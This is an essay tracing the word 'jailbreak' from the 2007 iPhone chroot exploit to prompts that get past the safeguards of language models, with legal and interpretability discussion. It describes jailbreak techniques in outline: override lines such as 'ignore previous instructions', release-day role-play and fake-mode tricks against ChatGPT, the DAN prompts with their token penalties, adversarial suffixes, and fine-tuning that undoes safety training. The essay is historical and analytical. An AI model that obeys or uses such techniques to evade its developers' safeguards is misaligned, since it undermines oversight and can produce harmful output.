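# The word "jailbreak": from iPhone hacking to language model prompts

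## What "jailbreak" meant for phones and consoles

Jailbreaking a phone, games console or similar device means removing restrictions that its manufacturer built in, so that the owner can run software of their choice. The practice dates from the summer of 2007 and the first iPhone. Since the end of 2022, people have also borrowed the word for an input that gets an AI language model to produce output that its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

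A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The user gives it a text, called the prompt, and the model continues or answers it. The model's weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, store what it has learned. After this first stage of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers therefore put it through safety training, which further changes the weights so that the model declines some requests, which is called a refusal, and answers others in an approved way. Many developers also give the model hidden instructions or run a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. "Guardrail" is a loose term for any of these measures.

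The noun "jailbreak" is much older than the iPhone. Merriam-Webster's entry *jailbreak* dates the noun, meaning a forcible escape from jail, to 1910. It dates the verb only to 2007 and gives it one meaning, to remove built-in limitations from an electronic device. In *Apple likes jailbroken iPhones, too*, the linguist Arnold Zwicky (2009) also reported finding no one who used the verb for breaking out of an actual jail. The verb seems to have come into English with the iPhone. Unlike a prisoner who breaks out, the phone is the object of the verb, and its owner jailbreaks it, usually against the manufacturer's wishes.

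### The jail in the first iPhone

When Apple began selling the iPhone on 29 June 2007, owners could not add programs to it, and in the United States it worked only with the carrier AT&T. Its operating system was a version of Mac OS X, which is a kind of Unix, and Unix has had a command named chroot ("change root") since 1979. The root is the topmost folder of the file system, written as a single slash, and it contains every other folder. An O'Reilly guide to iPhone hacking gives the example of a user named Joe, who can ordinarily look through the whole disk. After an administrator applies chroot, the slash refers to Joe's own folder, and he can no longer reach any file outside it. Unix users call this a chroot jail.

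iTunes, the program that copied music and photos from a computer to the phone, was in Joe's position. It worked through a small file-transfer service on the phone, and Apple had jailed that service in the media folder. The part of the storage that held the operating system was read-only as well.

A group of hackers called the iPhone Dev Team got past both obstacles in little more than a week. Fabien Sanglard, who reconstructed that summer from archived copies of the group's website, dates the solution to around 8 July. It used Apple's own repair procedure, in which iTunes put a phone into restore mode to reinstall its system. In that mode, the phone accepted commands to open either part of the storage and copy files anywhere. The hackers wrote a program that sent the same commands. They copied two settings files from the system area into the media folder, where iTunes could fetch them, edited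 them on a computer, and copied them back. One edit made the system area writable, and the other added a second file-transfer service that started at the phone's real root directory. After a restart, the computer could read and write the entire file system.

The group could now put files anywhere on the phone but had no way to make programs for it. Apple had released no development tools, so the hackers built their own, and by 19 July a member known as Nightwatch had a first independent program running. The group's wiki also credited Nightwatch with the "jail exploit".

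*iPhone Hacking Kit, the next generation* (2009) reposts instructions that it dates to August 2007. The instructions treat the jail as a state that a phone could leave and re-enter. Readers first broke the phone out of the "jail" that Apple had put it in and installed a program for remote access. A jailbroken phone would not synchronise with iTunes, so they pressed a button marked Jail to put it back. Because the page is a repost, it is weak evidence for the date, though its vocabulary matches the wiki's.

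Jailbreaking was separate from activation and carrier unlocking, although the same people worked on all three that summer. A new iPhone was useless until Apple's server sent it a signed activation record, which normally required an AT&T contract. On 3 July Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian programmer known as DVD Jon, published a program that got round this by sending every phone the same valid record. It worked because the phone's software did not check whether the record had been issued for that phone. Unlocking allowed calls on other carriers' networks. The first method required work on the phone's hardware, and a software-only unlock followed in September. The iPhone's radio was handled by a second processor, the baseband, which had its own memory and software, and a jailbreak did not alter it.

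The press drew these distinctions before it used the word "jailbreak". On 16 July, in *Hackers Close to Cracking iPhone*, Vaas (2007) treated Johansen's activation, the effort to write programs for the phone and the hope of cutting its tie to the carrier as separate matters. She did not use the word, although the hackers had jailbroken the phone a week earlier. In October, a new jailbreaking program, AppSnapp, came with a warning that it did not unlock the phone, and Computerworld's *iPhone iPod touch jailbreak app patches critical TIFF bug* repeated the warning. Owners who wanted to change carrier had to run a separate unlocking program after the jailbreak.

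### Where the word came from

By the autumn of 2007, the word had spread beyond the hackers' chat rooms. Rapid7's *A root shell in my pocket (and maybe yours)*, a security blog post of 25 September 2007, describes buying an iPhone and using it to "bypass activation, run jailbreak". On 9 October, Fortune's *iPhone Apps Reinstated, iPod Touch Hacked* (2007) put the verb in quotation marks. A day later, *iPhone, iPod Touch 1.1.1 Firmwares Jailbroken* (2007), posted by the contributor vertigoCiel on the technology site Slashdot, used it without quotation marks.

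In *Nominations for the American Dialect Society's 2007 Words-of-the-Year Vote*, society member Grant Barrett put forward "jailbreak", which he defined as "to hack or break into an electronic device closed by the manufacturer" to run programs that the user installs. He noted that iPhone owners were the main users of the word, though his definition covered any closed device. In May 2008 another member, Benjamin Barrett, collected forms of the word from the web in *Jailbreaking, unjailbreaking; PAQ*. They included "unjailbreak", for restoring a phone to its earlier state, and "unjailbreaked", which treats "break" as a regular verb and had 107 search hits. He thought the word might usefully distinguish making a device reconfigurable from hacking in general. In Zwicky's searches a year later, "jailbroken" was far more common than "jailbroke", and "jailbreaked" was the least common.

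Benjamin Barrett also offered an origin for the word. As he understood it, a program named Jailbreak could break the iPhone's security, and people had extended the name to any hack of the phone, whatever software they used. The Rapid7 post fits this, since "run jailbreak" reads like an instruction to start a program. His account plausibly explains how the word spread among owners who never looked at the file system, but not why anyone would give a program that name.

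A different theory came up on the society's mailing list in August 2008. Grant Barrett had posted a New York Times column that used "jail break of information", which he considered an offshoot of the iPhone sense. Dave Wilton (2008), in *Jailbreak, v*, objected that the columnist was only extending an old hacker slogan, "information wants to be free", and didn't need the iPhone sense to do so. Barrett (2008) replied that, as he understood it, the iPhone sense itself came from the slogan. When another member asked for evidence, Barrett supplied three citations: a forum post of 26 December 2007 about an iPod that "wants to be free", a Salon headline from January 2008, and a CrunchGear article from March. The earliest came more than five months after the first jailbreak. The citations show that writers soon connected jailbreaking with the slogan, but they don't show that the iPhone sense came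 from it.

The Unix jail has much better support. The hackers wrote of a jail exploit on their own wiki in the summer of 2007, when they had just escaped a jail in the technical sense. On 15 January 2008 Oram (2008), an editor at O'Reilly, wrote that the hackers "had to break into a chroot jail". "Into" is odd for an escape, but he named the right kind of jail. *iPhone Open Application Development*, by his author Jonathan Zdziarski (2008), was published that October. In its opening chapter, *Breaking Into and Setting Up the iPhone*, Zdziarski told readers that they had to free the phone from its jail "literally", and defined jailbreaking as breaking free from the chroot jail. The plainest statement from one of the hackers came later, in an online talk by George Hotz, a young member of the scene, on 17 July 2009. The iPhone Wiki's *iPhone Hacking Presentation* preserves listeners' notes of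 the talk. According to the notes, "jail" means a chroot jail, and a jailbreak gets the user out of a single folder and into the whole file system.

The notes date from two years after the event, and none of these sources records the word being coined. Still, the Unix explanation was in print within months, and it accounts for the choice of "jail", which the other two do not. It is also compatible with Zwicky's simpler view that the phone sense is a metaphor from the prison noun, since English already had a word for escaping from jail and the hackers were escaping from something called a jail.

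The technical meaning faded quickly. In an early 2009 filing, Apple's lawyers explained, without mentioning a jail, that people spoke of "jailbreaking" software because it "breaks" protection measures. By then the folder restriction was just one of several barriers, and the word covered getting past all of them.

### Consoles and Android

Console hacking is older than the iPhone. Owners of Sony's handheld console, the PlayStation Portable (PSP), were already running unofficial programs on it, and iPhone hackers borrowed from them. When Apple's firmware 1.1.1 closed the restore-mode route in September 2007, hackers switched to a flaw in the software that displayed TIFF images. According to the notes of Hotz's talk, the flaw came from the PSP scene. Visiting a web page with a specially made image was enough to jailbreak an iPhone. The page then repaired the flaw so that nobody else could use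 it against the phone.

The word "jailbreak" seems to have spread from phones to consoles. In August 2008, *Jailbreak, v* (Zimmer, 2008) included an Urban Dictionary entry that explained jailbreaking an iPhone by comparing it to installing other programs on a PSP. The entry's writer assumed that readers knew the PSP practice, and did not call it jailbreaking. PSP owners called unofficial programs "homebrew" and altered system software "custom firmware". None of the dialect society's records from 2007 to 2009 applies "jailbreak" to a console, although later writers used it for the PSP as well. The first prominent console use came in August 2010, when sellers began to offer a USB device for the PlayStation 3 called PS Jailbreak. Hotz had by then moved on to the same console, and Sony sued him in 2011.

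The Android term is "rooting", from root, the Unix account that can change any file. Its meaning largely overlaps with that of "jailbreaking", but the two were often done for different reasons. Most Android phones already let their owners install programs from outside the official store, so Android users rooted their phones to control the system itself, while many iPhone owners jailbroke theirs just to install an application. Engadget's *Library of Congress adds DMCA exception for jailbreaking or rooting your phone* (2010) used both words in its headline.

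### The 2010 copyright exemption

That headline reported a change in American copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The iPhone's firmware is a copyrighted work, so getting past its checks could break the law. Because the ban can apply even to someone who doesn't intend to copy anything, the statute allows exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, may exempt particular classes of works for the next three years if the ban is hampering lawful uses of them.

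The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked for an exemption for phones in the round that opened in October 2008. It argued that some jailbreaks complied with Apple's licence because they added software without altering Apple's, just as installing a printer driver does not modify a computer's operating system. It also argued that buyers own the copy of the firmware on their phones, and that copyright law lets the owner of a copy adapt it. Its fallback argument was that jailbreaking fell under fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed uses of protected works, because it was private and noncommercial and did not harm the market for the firmware.

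Apple answered that a jailbroken phone contained an unauthorised, infringing derivative of its software, and that its customers only licensed the software and had no right to adapt it. It also thought the proceeding was the wrong place for the argument, and that the foundation was attacking a successful business model. In seven months, the App Store had grown to more than 15,000 applications and 500 million downloads.

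The decision came in July 2010, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2010) explains it. The Register did not accept that Apple's contract authorised jailbreaking, and she could not determine who owned the copy of the firmware inside a phone. But she found the fair use argument compelling. The purpose of jailbreaking was to make the owner's own device do more. Jailbreakers reused almost all of Apple's firmware, but she gave the amount reused little weight because a typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes out of more than 8 million. Apple feared harm to its reputation and to the integrity of its "ecosystem", and she concluded that copyright does not protect a manufacturer against that. The telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department disagreed. It warned that an exemption might deter innovation by making development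 costs harder to recover, and it wanted other authorities to settle the policy question.

The exemption covered only telephone handsets, not consoles, and only circumvention for the sole purpose of running lawfully obtained applications. Carrier unlocking had a separate exemption, first granted in 2006. The EFF explained to its supporters that Apple could still use technical barriers and contracts against jailbreakers, and that the law might still prevent people from distributing jailbreaking tools.

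Even so, the ruling helped make the word respectable. The Copyright Office introduced it in 2010 as a colloquialism in quotation marks, but a few pages later used it as an ordinary verb, in the phrase "when one jailbreaks a smartphone." Philip Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *No one ever went to jail for jailbreaking*, remarked that Apple had never tried to impose the $2,500 fine that the law seemed to allow. A government office had now found jailbreaking fair, largely because the jailbreaker had bought the phone and was altering it for private use. The office returned to the word in 2024, when it compared the phone and AI senses.

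## How the word passed to language models

By the spring of 2022, people had found ways to make a language model ignore its instructions. They called these methods "command injection" or "adversarial examples" and, from the autumn, mostly "prompt injection". "Jailbreak" caught on only after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year.

### Names for the attacks on GPT-3

OpenAI sold programmers access to its language model GPT-3, which they built into their own software. A programmer wrote an instruction, such as to translate a text into French, and the software combined it with the user's text and sent both to GPT-3 as a single prompt. Nothing in the prompt reliably marked where the programmer's words ended and the user's began.

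In early May 2022, staff at Preamble, a small AI security company based in Pittsburgh, gave GPT-3 a list of sentences to label true or false. When they added a line telling it to disregard its earlier instructions and label a sentence about a banana false, it did so. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported the problem to OpenAI on 3 May, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. Preamble then kept the report private until September.

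Jeremy McHugh, Preamble's chief executive, recalls in the company's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that he called the attack "command injection" in a patent application. He took the name from an older kind of attack, in which hostile input gets a computer to run commands. He does not date the application or say that the email of 3 May used the term.

The term "prompt injection" appeared in public that same month. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection, "like, a prompt-injection attack". SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types as a username into an SQL command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead and make the database run it, perhaps deleting its table of users.

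Preamble's researchers described their discovery in different terms. *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), submitted on 5 September, borrows "adversarial examples" from machine learning, where it means inputs altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. The term suited their experiment, in which an attack succeeded if the model gave a wrong label. They wrote 40 hostile instructions and tried them on GPT-3 and several smaller models. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on BERT, an older model from Google, and 67.5% of the time on two related models. The paper also uses "injection" as the heading of the template for the hostile instructions.

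Six days later Riley Goodside, who was posting experiments with GPT-3 on Twitter, showed the same weakness with a translation task. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to ignore its directions and produce a taunt. GPT-3 printed "Haha pwned!!", even when he had warned it in his own instructions that the text might contain a trick. The next day the software developer Simon Willison gave the attack its lasting name, "prompt injection." In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) argued that the attack exploited a security flaw and that the name was the obvious one, since programmers were assembling prompts just as careless programmers had assembled SQL commands. He later credited @himbodhisattva with coining the term four months before he did.

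The name "prompt injection" spread within the week. On 15 September, Twitter users found that they could take over a GPT-3 bot that replied to tweets about remote work. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot soon shut down. Ars Technica and The Register both used the name in headlines listed by the AI Incident Database. Preamble adopted it too. On 23 September, its researcher Jon Cefalu wrote in a comment on the blog Schneier on Security (2022) that he had found the flaw in May, and his link to the company's disclosure contained the words "prompt injection".

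"Jailbreak" would have been a poor name for most of this. Goodside had overridden the instructions of an application, in his demonstration only a translator, to make GPT-3 print "Haha pwned!!" OpenAI had no objection to that phrase and had not trained GPT-3 to avoid it. The early GPT-3 also refused very little, so users rarely had a refusal to get around. McHugh recalls that it would explain how to hot-wire a car to anyone who asked.

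Some early attacks fell between prompt injection and jailbreaking. One of Preamble's first successful tests told GPT-3 to ignore its previous commands and write a hateful story. OpenAI had by then begun training its models on human feedback, partly to make them safer. In 2026, McHugh described the effects of such early attacks as "modern jailbreak outcomes", but in September 2022 neither Willison nor the headline writers used the word "jailbreak".

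### ChatGPT's release week

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022, which let anyone talk to a language model directly. ChatGPT refused some requests. When a user asked how to hot-wire a car, for example, it replied that this was illegal and could be dangerous. The situation was now much more like that of the iPhone in 2007, in that a company had restricted its own product and some users wanted what the restriction blocked.

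Users got round the refusals within a day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their methods in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. Some users asked for the forbidden material inside a story or a poem, or told ChatGPT it was an actor playing a part. Others told it that it had entered a special mode for improving its filter, or asked for examples of how a badly behaved AI would answer. Some attempts failed, including one by a user who claimed to need the information to make a novel accurate. Mowshowitz also saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards. A short request to switch modes that worked on 4 December failed a day later, although a longer version still worked.

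Apart from the title, Mowshowitz used the word "jailbreak" only in a joke that ChatGPT could jailbreak itself if someone asked it nicely for ways around its own refusals. Elsewhere he wrote about breaking through "safeguards" and about "prompt engineering methods". He didn't define "jailbreak" or put it in quotation marks, so he evidently expected readers to understand it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used the participle "jailbroken" when he argued that OpenAI had nobody on its team who was creative enough at breaking things, "so it got jailbroken in a day". A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Mowshowitz had also posted his collection, disputed this account of OpenAI but not the word. The commenter thought OpenAI's staff most likely knew before the release that users could get ChatGPT to answer inappropriate requests. Yudkowsky replied that OpenAI could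 settle such doubts in future by writing down its predictions in advance and later showing them to critics.

It is not known who first used "jailbreak" of a language model. The text game AI Dungeon, the chatbot service Character.AI and several image generators restricted what their users could produce before ChatGPT did, and someone may well have written of jailbreaking one of them. None of the accounts from 2022 and 2023 gives a dated example of this. Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky each used the word as if it needed no introduction. That would be equally natural if the word was already circulating among people who played with these models or if both writers were extending the phone sense, which technically minded readers had known for fifteen years. There is therefore good evidence that the word spread with ChatGPT's release, but not that this use of it began then.

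The term "prompt injection" remained in use. On 5 December 2022, Jose Selvi, a researcher at the security firm NCC Group, published *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, which credited Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with making the attack public. Meanwhile, people were using prompt injection to make ChatGPT print its hidden instructions, and some of them considered this another way to jailbreak it.

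### DAN and its numbered versions

In mid-December, the scattered tricks gained a recognizable name, DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". DAN was a long role-play prompt that circulated on Reddit. The user asked ChatGPT to answer as a different AI, which had escaped the usual confines and did not have to follow the rules. A language model always answers in some persona, and the user was asking for one other than ChatGPT's usual polite assistant. The early version had ChatGPT answer each question twice, once in its own manner and once in DAN's.

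The sources disagree about who wrote the DAN prompt. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the Reddit user u/Seabout with the first guide, on 15 December 2022. Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, instead names u/walkerspider, an electrical engineering student. He told her that he had seen other users making "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one, and that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing. Her account has the advantage of this interview, but she dates his post only to December.

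Other users then issued new versions as if DAN were a piece of software. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0, which it calls a patch, to 16 December and DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023. DAN 5.0, by u/SessionGloomy, followed on 4 February. This prompt gave the character 35 tokens, which worked like points, and took away four each time the character refused to answer. The character would die if it ran out. DAN 6.0 and a shorter prompt, SAM (for "Simple DAN"), both appeared three days later.

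Users wrote new versions because the old ones stopped working, much as iPhone hackers had needed new methods after Apple's updates. It is less clear how far OpenAI caused the failures. The company declined to comment to Vice in February and did not immediately answer Getahun, so the evidence of a contest over DAN is largely what users saw ChatGPT do.

DAN's makers complained about restrictions much as iPhone owners had, though they could not claim to own what they were jailbreaking. David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, told Getahun that OpenAI was right to take responsibility for its model but had made it "too restrictive". The makers she interviewed generally agreed that some filters should exist.

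### The iPhone comparison in the press

Reporters made the connection with phones explicit in early 2023. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, from early February, put the verb in quotation marks in its headline and explained that users were trying to jailbreak ChatGPT "like you would an iPhone" when you want to run unapproved apps. The jailbreaks it described involved role play, like those Mowshowitz's readers had seen two months earlier, but Vice's audience might have known only the phone sense of the word.

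In April 2023 Fortune carried a Bloomberg article, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), that put the noun in quotation marks, as the magazine had once done with the iPhone verb. Metz called the term "an homage" to the ways people get round the restrictions on devices such as iPhones. The description is Metz's own, though it appears beside remarks by Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society. Burrell placed the people involved in a Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools that goes back to the phone phreaks of the 1950s, who tampered with telephone networks, and she thought that most of what she saw was playful.

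Neither Vice nor Metz identified an early user of the word who had the iPhone in mind, so their articles show how people understood it in 2023 but are only indirect evidence of where it came from. Still, it is hard to doubt that the word came from phone jailbreaking. The verb had scarcely any other established meaning, and a prompt that bypasses a maker's restrictions is much more like a phone jailbreak than a prison escape.

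Metz also recorded a change in the noun "jailbreak", which could now mean a piece of text that people copy and pass on. Her main subject was Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who had started a website called Jailbreak Chat early that year. Visitors could add prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. The noun had changed in a similar way when it was applied to phones, as people used it for both the act of freeing a phone and the program that did it.

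### Research papers, dictionaries and security catalogues

Researchers adopted the word at about the same time. *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT* (2023), from April, tested whether the model would reveal personal information from its training data. Its results table lists "jailbreaking prompt" as an experimental condition, abbreviated "JP". A direct request recovered none of 88 frequently occurring email addresses, while the jailbreaking prompt recovered 26. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), from May, collected 78 working jailbreak prompts of the kind users had been trading on Reddit since December, and used them in 31,200 queries to test ChatGPT's protections.

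Rao, Naik and colleagues (2023) also posted the first version of *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* in May. In the revised version, they wrote that the term "prompt injection" came first, in blog posts, and that "jailbreak" soon stood for the same phenomenon. The dates support that order, but it is more doubtful that the two terms meant the same thing, because ChatGPT's users had mostly been getting past refusals, and Goodside's example did not involve any. Rao and colleagues used that example to illustrate a "jailbreaking pipeline", although nobody had called the attack a jailbreak when it happened.

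They also traced the word to a different origin, the "privilege escalation" exploits of operating systems, which give a user more rights over a computer than its owner granted. They cited no early use to support this. This origin does not really conflict with the iPhone account, since a phone jailbreak gives its user the same kind of additional rights.

By July, the word was appearing in a paper's title without quotation marks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) kept the marks in its text when noting that "jailbreaks" for ChatGPT had spread on social media since its release. It reserved the term for attempts to get behaviour that a model's safety training had taught it to avoid. Researchers soon used the word in the names of their tools. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) lists EasyJailbreak, a collection of attack methods, and JailbreakEval,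 an evaluation of about 90 attacks that researchers had proposed between May 2023 and April 2024.

As the word became routine, accounts of its history became less accurate. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) traces it to the first iPhone but credits the first jailbreak to George Hotz and describes it as a way to free the phone from AT&T, which was carrier unlocking rather than jailbreaking.

Security organisations have adopted the term but classify jailbreaking differently from researchers such as Wei. According to the security company Pillar Security, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Willison complained in March 2024 that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking".

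General dictionaries have been slower to add the language-model sense. As of May 2026, Merriam-Webster still defined the verb only for electronic devices, although one of its automatically collected examples, from November 2025, concerned jailbreaking AI with poems. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary also defines the verb only for devices such as mobile phones. Dictionary.com has a broader sense of the noun, for getting round restrictions on "any computer system or digital content", which could cover chatbots but does not mention them. The security company Kaspersky recognises the new sense most clearly, writing in its specialist glossary that jailbreaking "now also refers to" methods for bypassing a model's restrictions.

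Newspapers already use "jailbreak" for AI models, ahead of the dictionary definitions. Dictionary.com's recent examples include the BBC and the Wall Street Journal using the word this way in June 2026. That same month, the Journal also used it in the older sense, for a US Army effort to get data out of its own tanks and armoured vehicles. In July, the Journal pointed out that nobody can jailbreak a model into revealing dangerous knowledge that its weights do not contain.

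## The picture of safety training as a cage

The two kinds of jailbreak differ most in whether they modify the system itself. The iPhone hackers of 2007 rewrote files on the phone, which changed how it behaved from then on. Someone who jailbreaks a language model with a prompt changes only the text that the model continues, not its weights.

| | Device jailbreak | Prompt jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
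| Who imposes the restriction | The manufacturer | The model's developer |
| Who breaks it | Usually the device's owner | A user, who seldom owns the model |
| What is freed | The device, which can now run software of the owner's choice | Answers that the model would otherwise have refused to give |
| What changes physically | Files in the device's storage | Nothing in the weights |
| How long it lasts | Until someone restores or replaces the software | Usually one conversation |

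People save jailbreak prompts and share them, as they did with DAN, and a prompt may keep working until the developer retrains the model or adds a filter that catches it. But each user has to enter the prompt themselves, because one user's successful jailbreak doesn't change the model.

Even so, the word invites people to picture safety training as a cage with the model inside. That picture combines four claims:

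1. Something complete existed before the developer restricted it.
2. The restriction is separate from the thing it restricts.
3. The prompt removes the restriction or gets past it.
4. What then appears is the model's true self.

The first three were true of the original iPhone. Apple had built a working Unix system, the jail confined a single file-transfer service, and the hackers escaped it by editing two settings files. The question of a true self hardly arose. Language models fit the picture less well.

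### What exists before safety training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compare a model at this stage to an author who can write many characters (*The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). In one of their examples, a model continues a story about a woman who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what each character knows and wants.

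Such a model can already serve as a rough assistant if its prompt is formatted as a conversation with one. On this account, later training refines the assistant character without replacing the author. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how far a model is answering as an AI assistant. The pretrained versions of those models had the same direction, but there it seemed to represent assistant-like human characters.

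People who objected to the word "jailbreak" in online arguments about ChatGPT made a similar point less formally. A model trained on the internet can produce both hateful text and kind, careful text because its training data contained plenty of both. One objector compared a chatbot's persona to the flat image that a solid object casts on a screen. Turning the object changes the image, but no image is the object itself, so on this view a persona can't imprison a model any more than a flat image can hold a solid object.

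The cage picture is partly right. If a jailbroken model gives a correct answer to a dangerous question, it probably learned the material in pretraining, before anyone taught it to refuse. But the picture is misleading about the model's character, because the helpful assistant that users want to free is itself largely a product of the later training. Pretraining doesn't produce a finished assistant that answers everything and then has to be confined.

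### Which restrictions are separate from the model

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sorts guardrails into three kinds: external filters, hidden instructions, and safety training, which the office calls alignment training. External filters are programs that intercept a prompt before it reaches the model, or an output before it reaches the user. They range from simple keyword checks to a second language model used to detect text that breaks the rules. Hidden instructions are text that the operator adds to the user's prompt without showing the user.

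The cage picture suits external filters best. An operator can switch a filter off and still have the same model, and a model behind a filter may well produce a forbidden answer that the user never sees. Hidden instructions are separate from the model in that the operator can delete them, but while they are in place they influence it as the user's words do, as part of the text it continues.

Safety training is harder to separate from the model because it changes the same weights that store what the model learned earlier, so the finished model contains no untouched copy of the pretrained one. Some developers also say this training is meant to do more than teach refusals. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have. Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always match the document,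 so the document is better evidence of what the company intends than of what the training achieves.

Evidence from inside models is mixed. According to Marks and colleagues, most of the internal features that researchers can identify in a pretrained model still represent similar concepts after later training. One study found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the later version. But new features often relate to refusal and other assistant behaviors, so training may add something like a filter, though one that is part of the model's weights.

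Training also affects what the model writes outside the assistant's replies. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in it, the model always changed the subject. In another test, the model was asked to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task that Claude favours and a harmful one. It made the coin land on the favoured task 88% of the time and on the harmful one 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the pretrained model typically gave the two results about equal odds. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals belong to a thin outer layer, because the model was not writing as the assistant in either test.

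Developers who plan for it may be able to build a restriction that is easier to separate from the rest of the model. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to particular modules, which the developer can then switch on or off. That arrangement could fairly be called a locked room, but it controls what the model knows, whereas ordinary safety training mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge.

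### Whether a prompt gets past anything

In 2024 this became a legal question. Researchers who test AI systems for bias and other faults asked for an exemption from an American law, Section 1201, like the one phone owners had won in 2010. They feared that getting round a guardrail might count as circumventing a technical measure. At a hearing on 17 April (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council listed three such measures: account requirements, limits on how often a user may send requests, and guardrails. David Taylor, a lawyer for the organisation that licenses DVD copy protection, answered that it was important to establish what the researchers were circumventing, and that passwords were the only thing he had heard mentioned that seemed to him like a traditional access control.

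The Register of Copyrights largely agreed with him. The statute protects a measure only if it "effectively controls access to a work", which means that a user must ordinarily supply information or apply a process, with the owner's authority, to get in, as with a password. The Register found that none of the three kinds of guardrail meets this test, because anyone with access to a chatbot can type a prompt, and a "near infinite variety" of prompts will get through the filters and produce an answer.

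She added that the line between allowed and forbidden prompts is blurred. In one test she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody was attacking them. In another, of 200 requests, a set of guardrails blocked 97–99% of the harmful ones but also 2–5% of the helpful ones. People also disagree about which content a filter should block.

Even if guardrails did control access, the Register doubted that jailbreak prompts circumvented them. She wrote that such prompts were "not analogous" to the jailbreaking in her office's earlier rulings, which meant getting into a device's operating system to install or remove software. A jailbreak prompt is text designed to draw out an undesirable answer despite the model's training and without setting off a filter. The evidence before her did not show that a system processes such a prompt differently from any other, or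 that the prompt disables or impairs the safeguards. If the company then suspends the user, it does so because of its terms of service.

Researchers have found strings of seemingly random text, called adversarial suffixes, that make a model comply when added to a request it would normally refuse. In a footnote, she considered these the example most like traditional circumvention, and they gave her the most pause. But even they might not bypass the training any more than a cleverly worded prompt does, or an innocent prompt that happens to produce a forbidden answer.

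Marks and colleagues explain such strings in a way that partly supports her. They suspect that the strings exploit something like bugs in the model, so that it still plays the assistant but does so badly. They compare this to changing how a character behaves by getting the story's author drunk. Getting the author drunk is interference, but it doesn't remove a barrier.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, is closer to what the iPhone hackers did because it makes a lasting change to the model's weights. The researchers had pointed to a study in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, sometimes by accident. The Register saw this as further reason to doubt that the training was an effective control, since people could undo it without meaning to.

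The telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department disagreed with her about prompts, arguing that a prompt does circumvent a technical measure if it extracts hidden instructions that a developer has trained the model not to reveal. The Register was not persuaded, and on her recommendation the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption. Phone owners had needed the exemption they got in 2010 because jailbreaking a phone could break the law. The AI researchers were refused one largely because the Register thought the law probably did not cover what they did. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose analysis Geiger co-wrote, welcomed the reasoning but warned that researchers still had no formal protection, and that other techniques and other anti-hacking laws might still get them into legal trouble.

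The Register was interpreting one statute about access to copyrighted works, based on the evidence the parties had submitted. Her conclusion doesn't settle whether a prompt gets past a restriction in the everyday sense. If ChatGPT refuses a question but answers it when the user rewords it, the user has got past the refusal, and the Register accepted that such prompts may avoid "the intent" of the safeguards. "Getting past" is close to literal for a filter, because the text has to pass through a separate program. Safety training doesn't add a separate program. The same weights process both versions of the question and produce a refusal for only one of them.

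### How deep safety training goes

In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why the same model might refuse one version of a request and answer another, and traced both to how developers train models. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and penalise it for refusing harmless instructions, so a prompt can bring the two aims into conflict. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that pretraining is much broader than safety training, so a model may be able to handle a kind of request that its safety training never covered.

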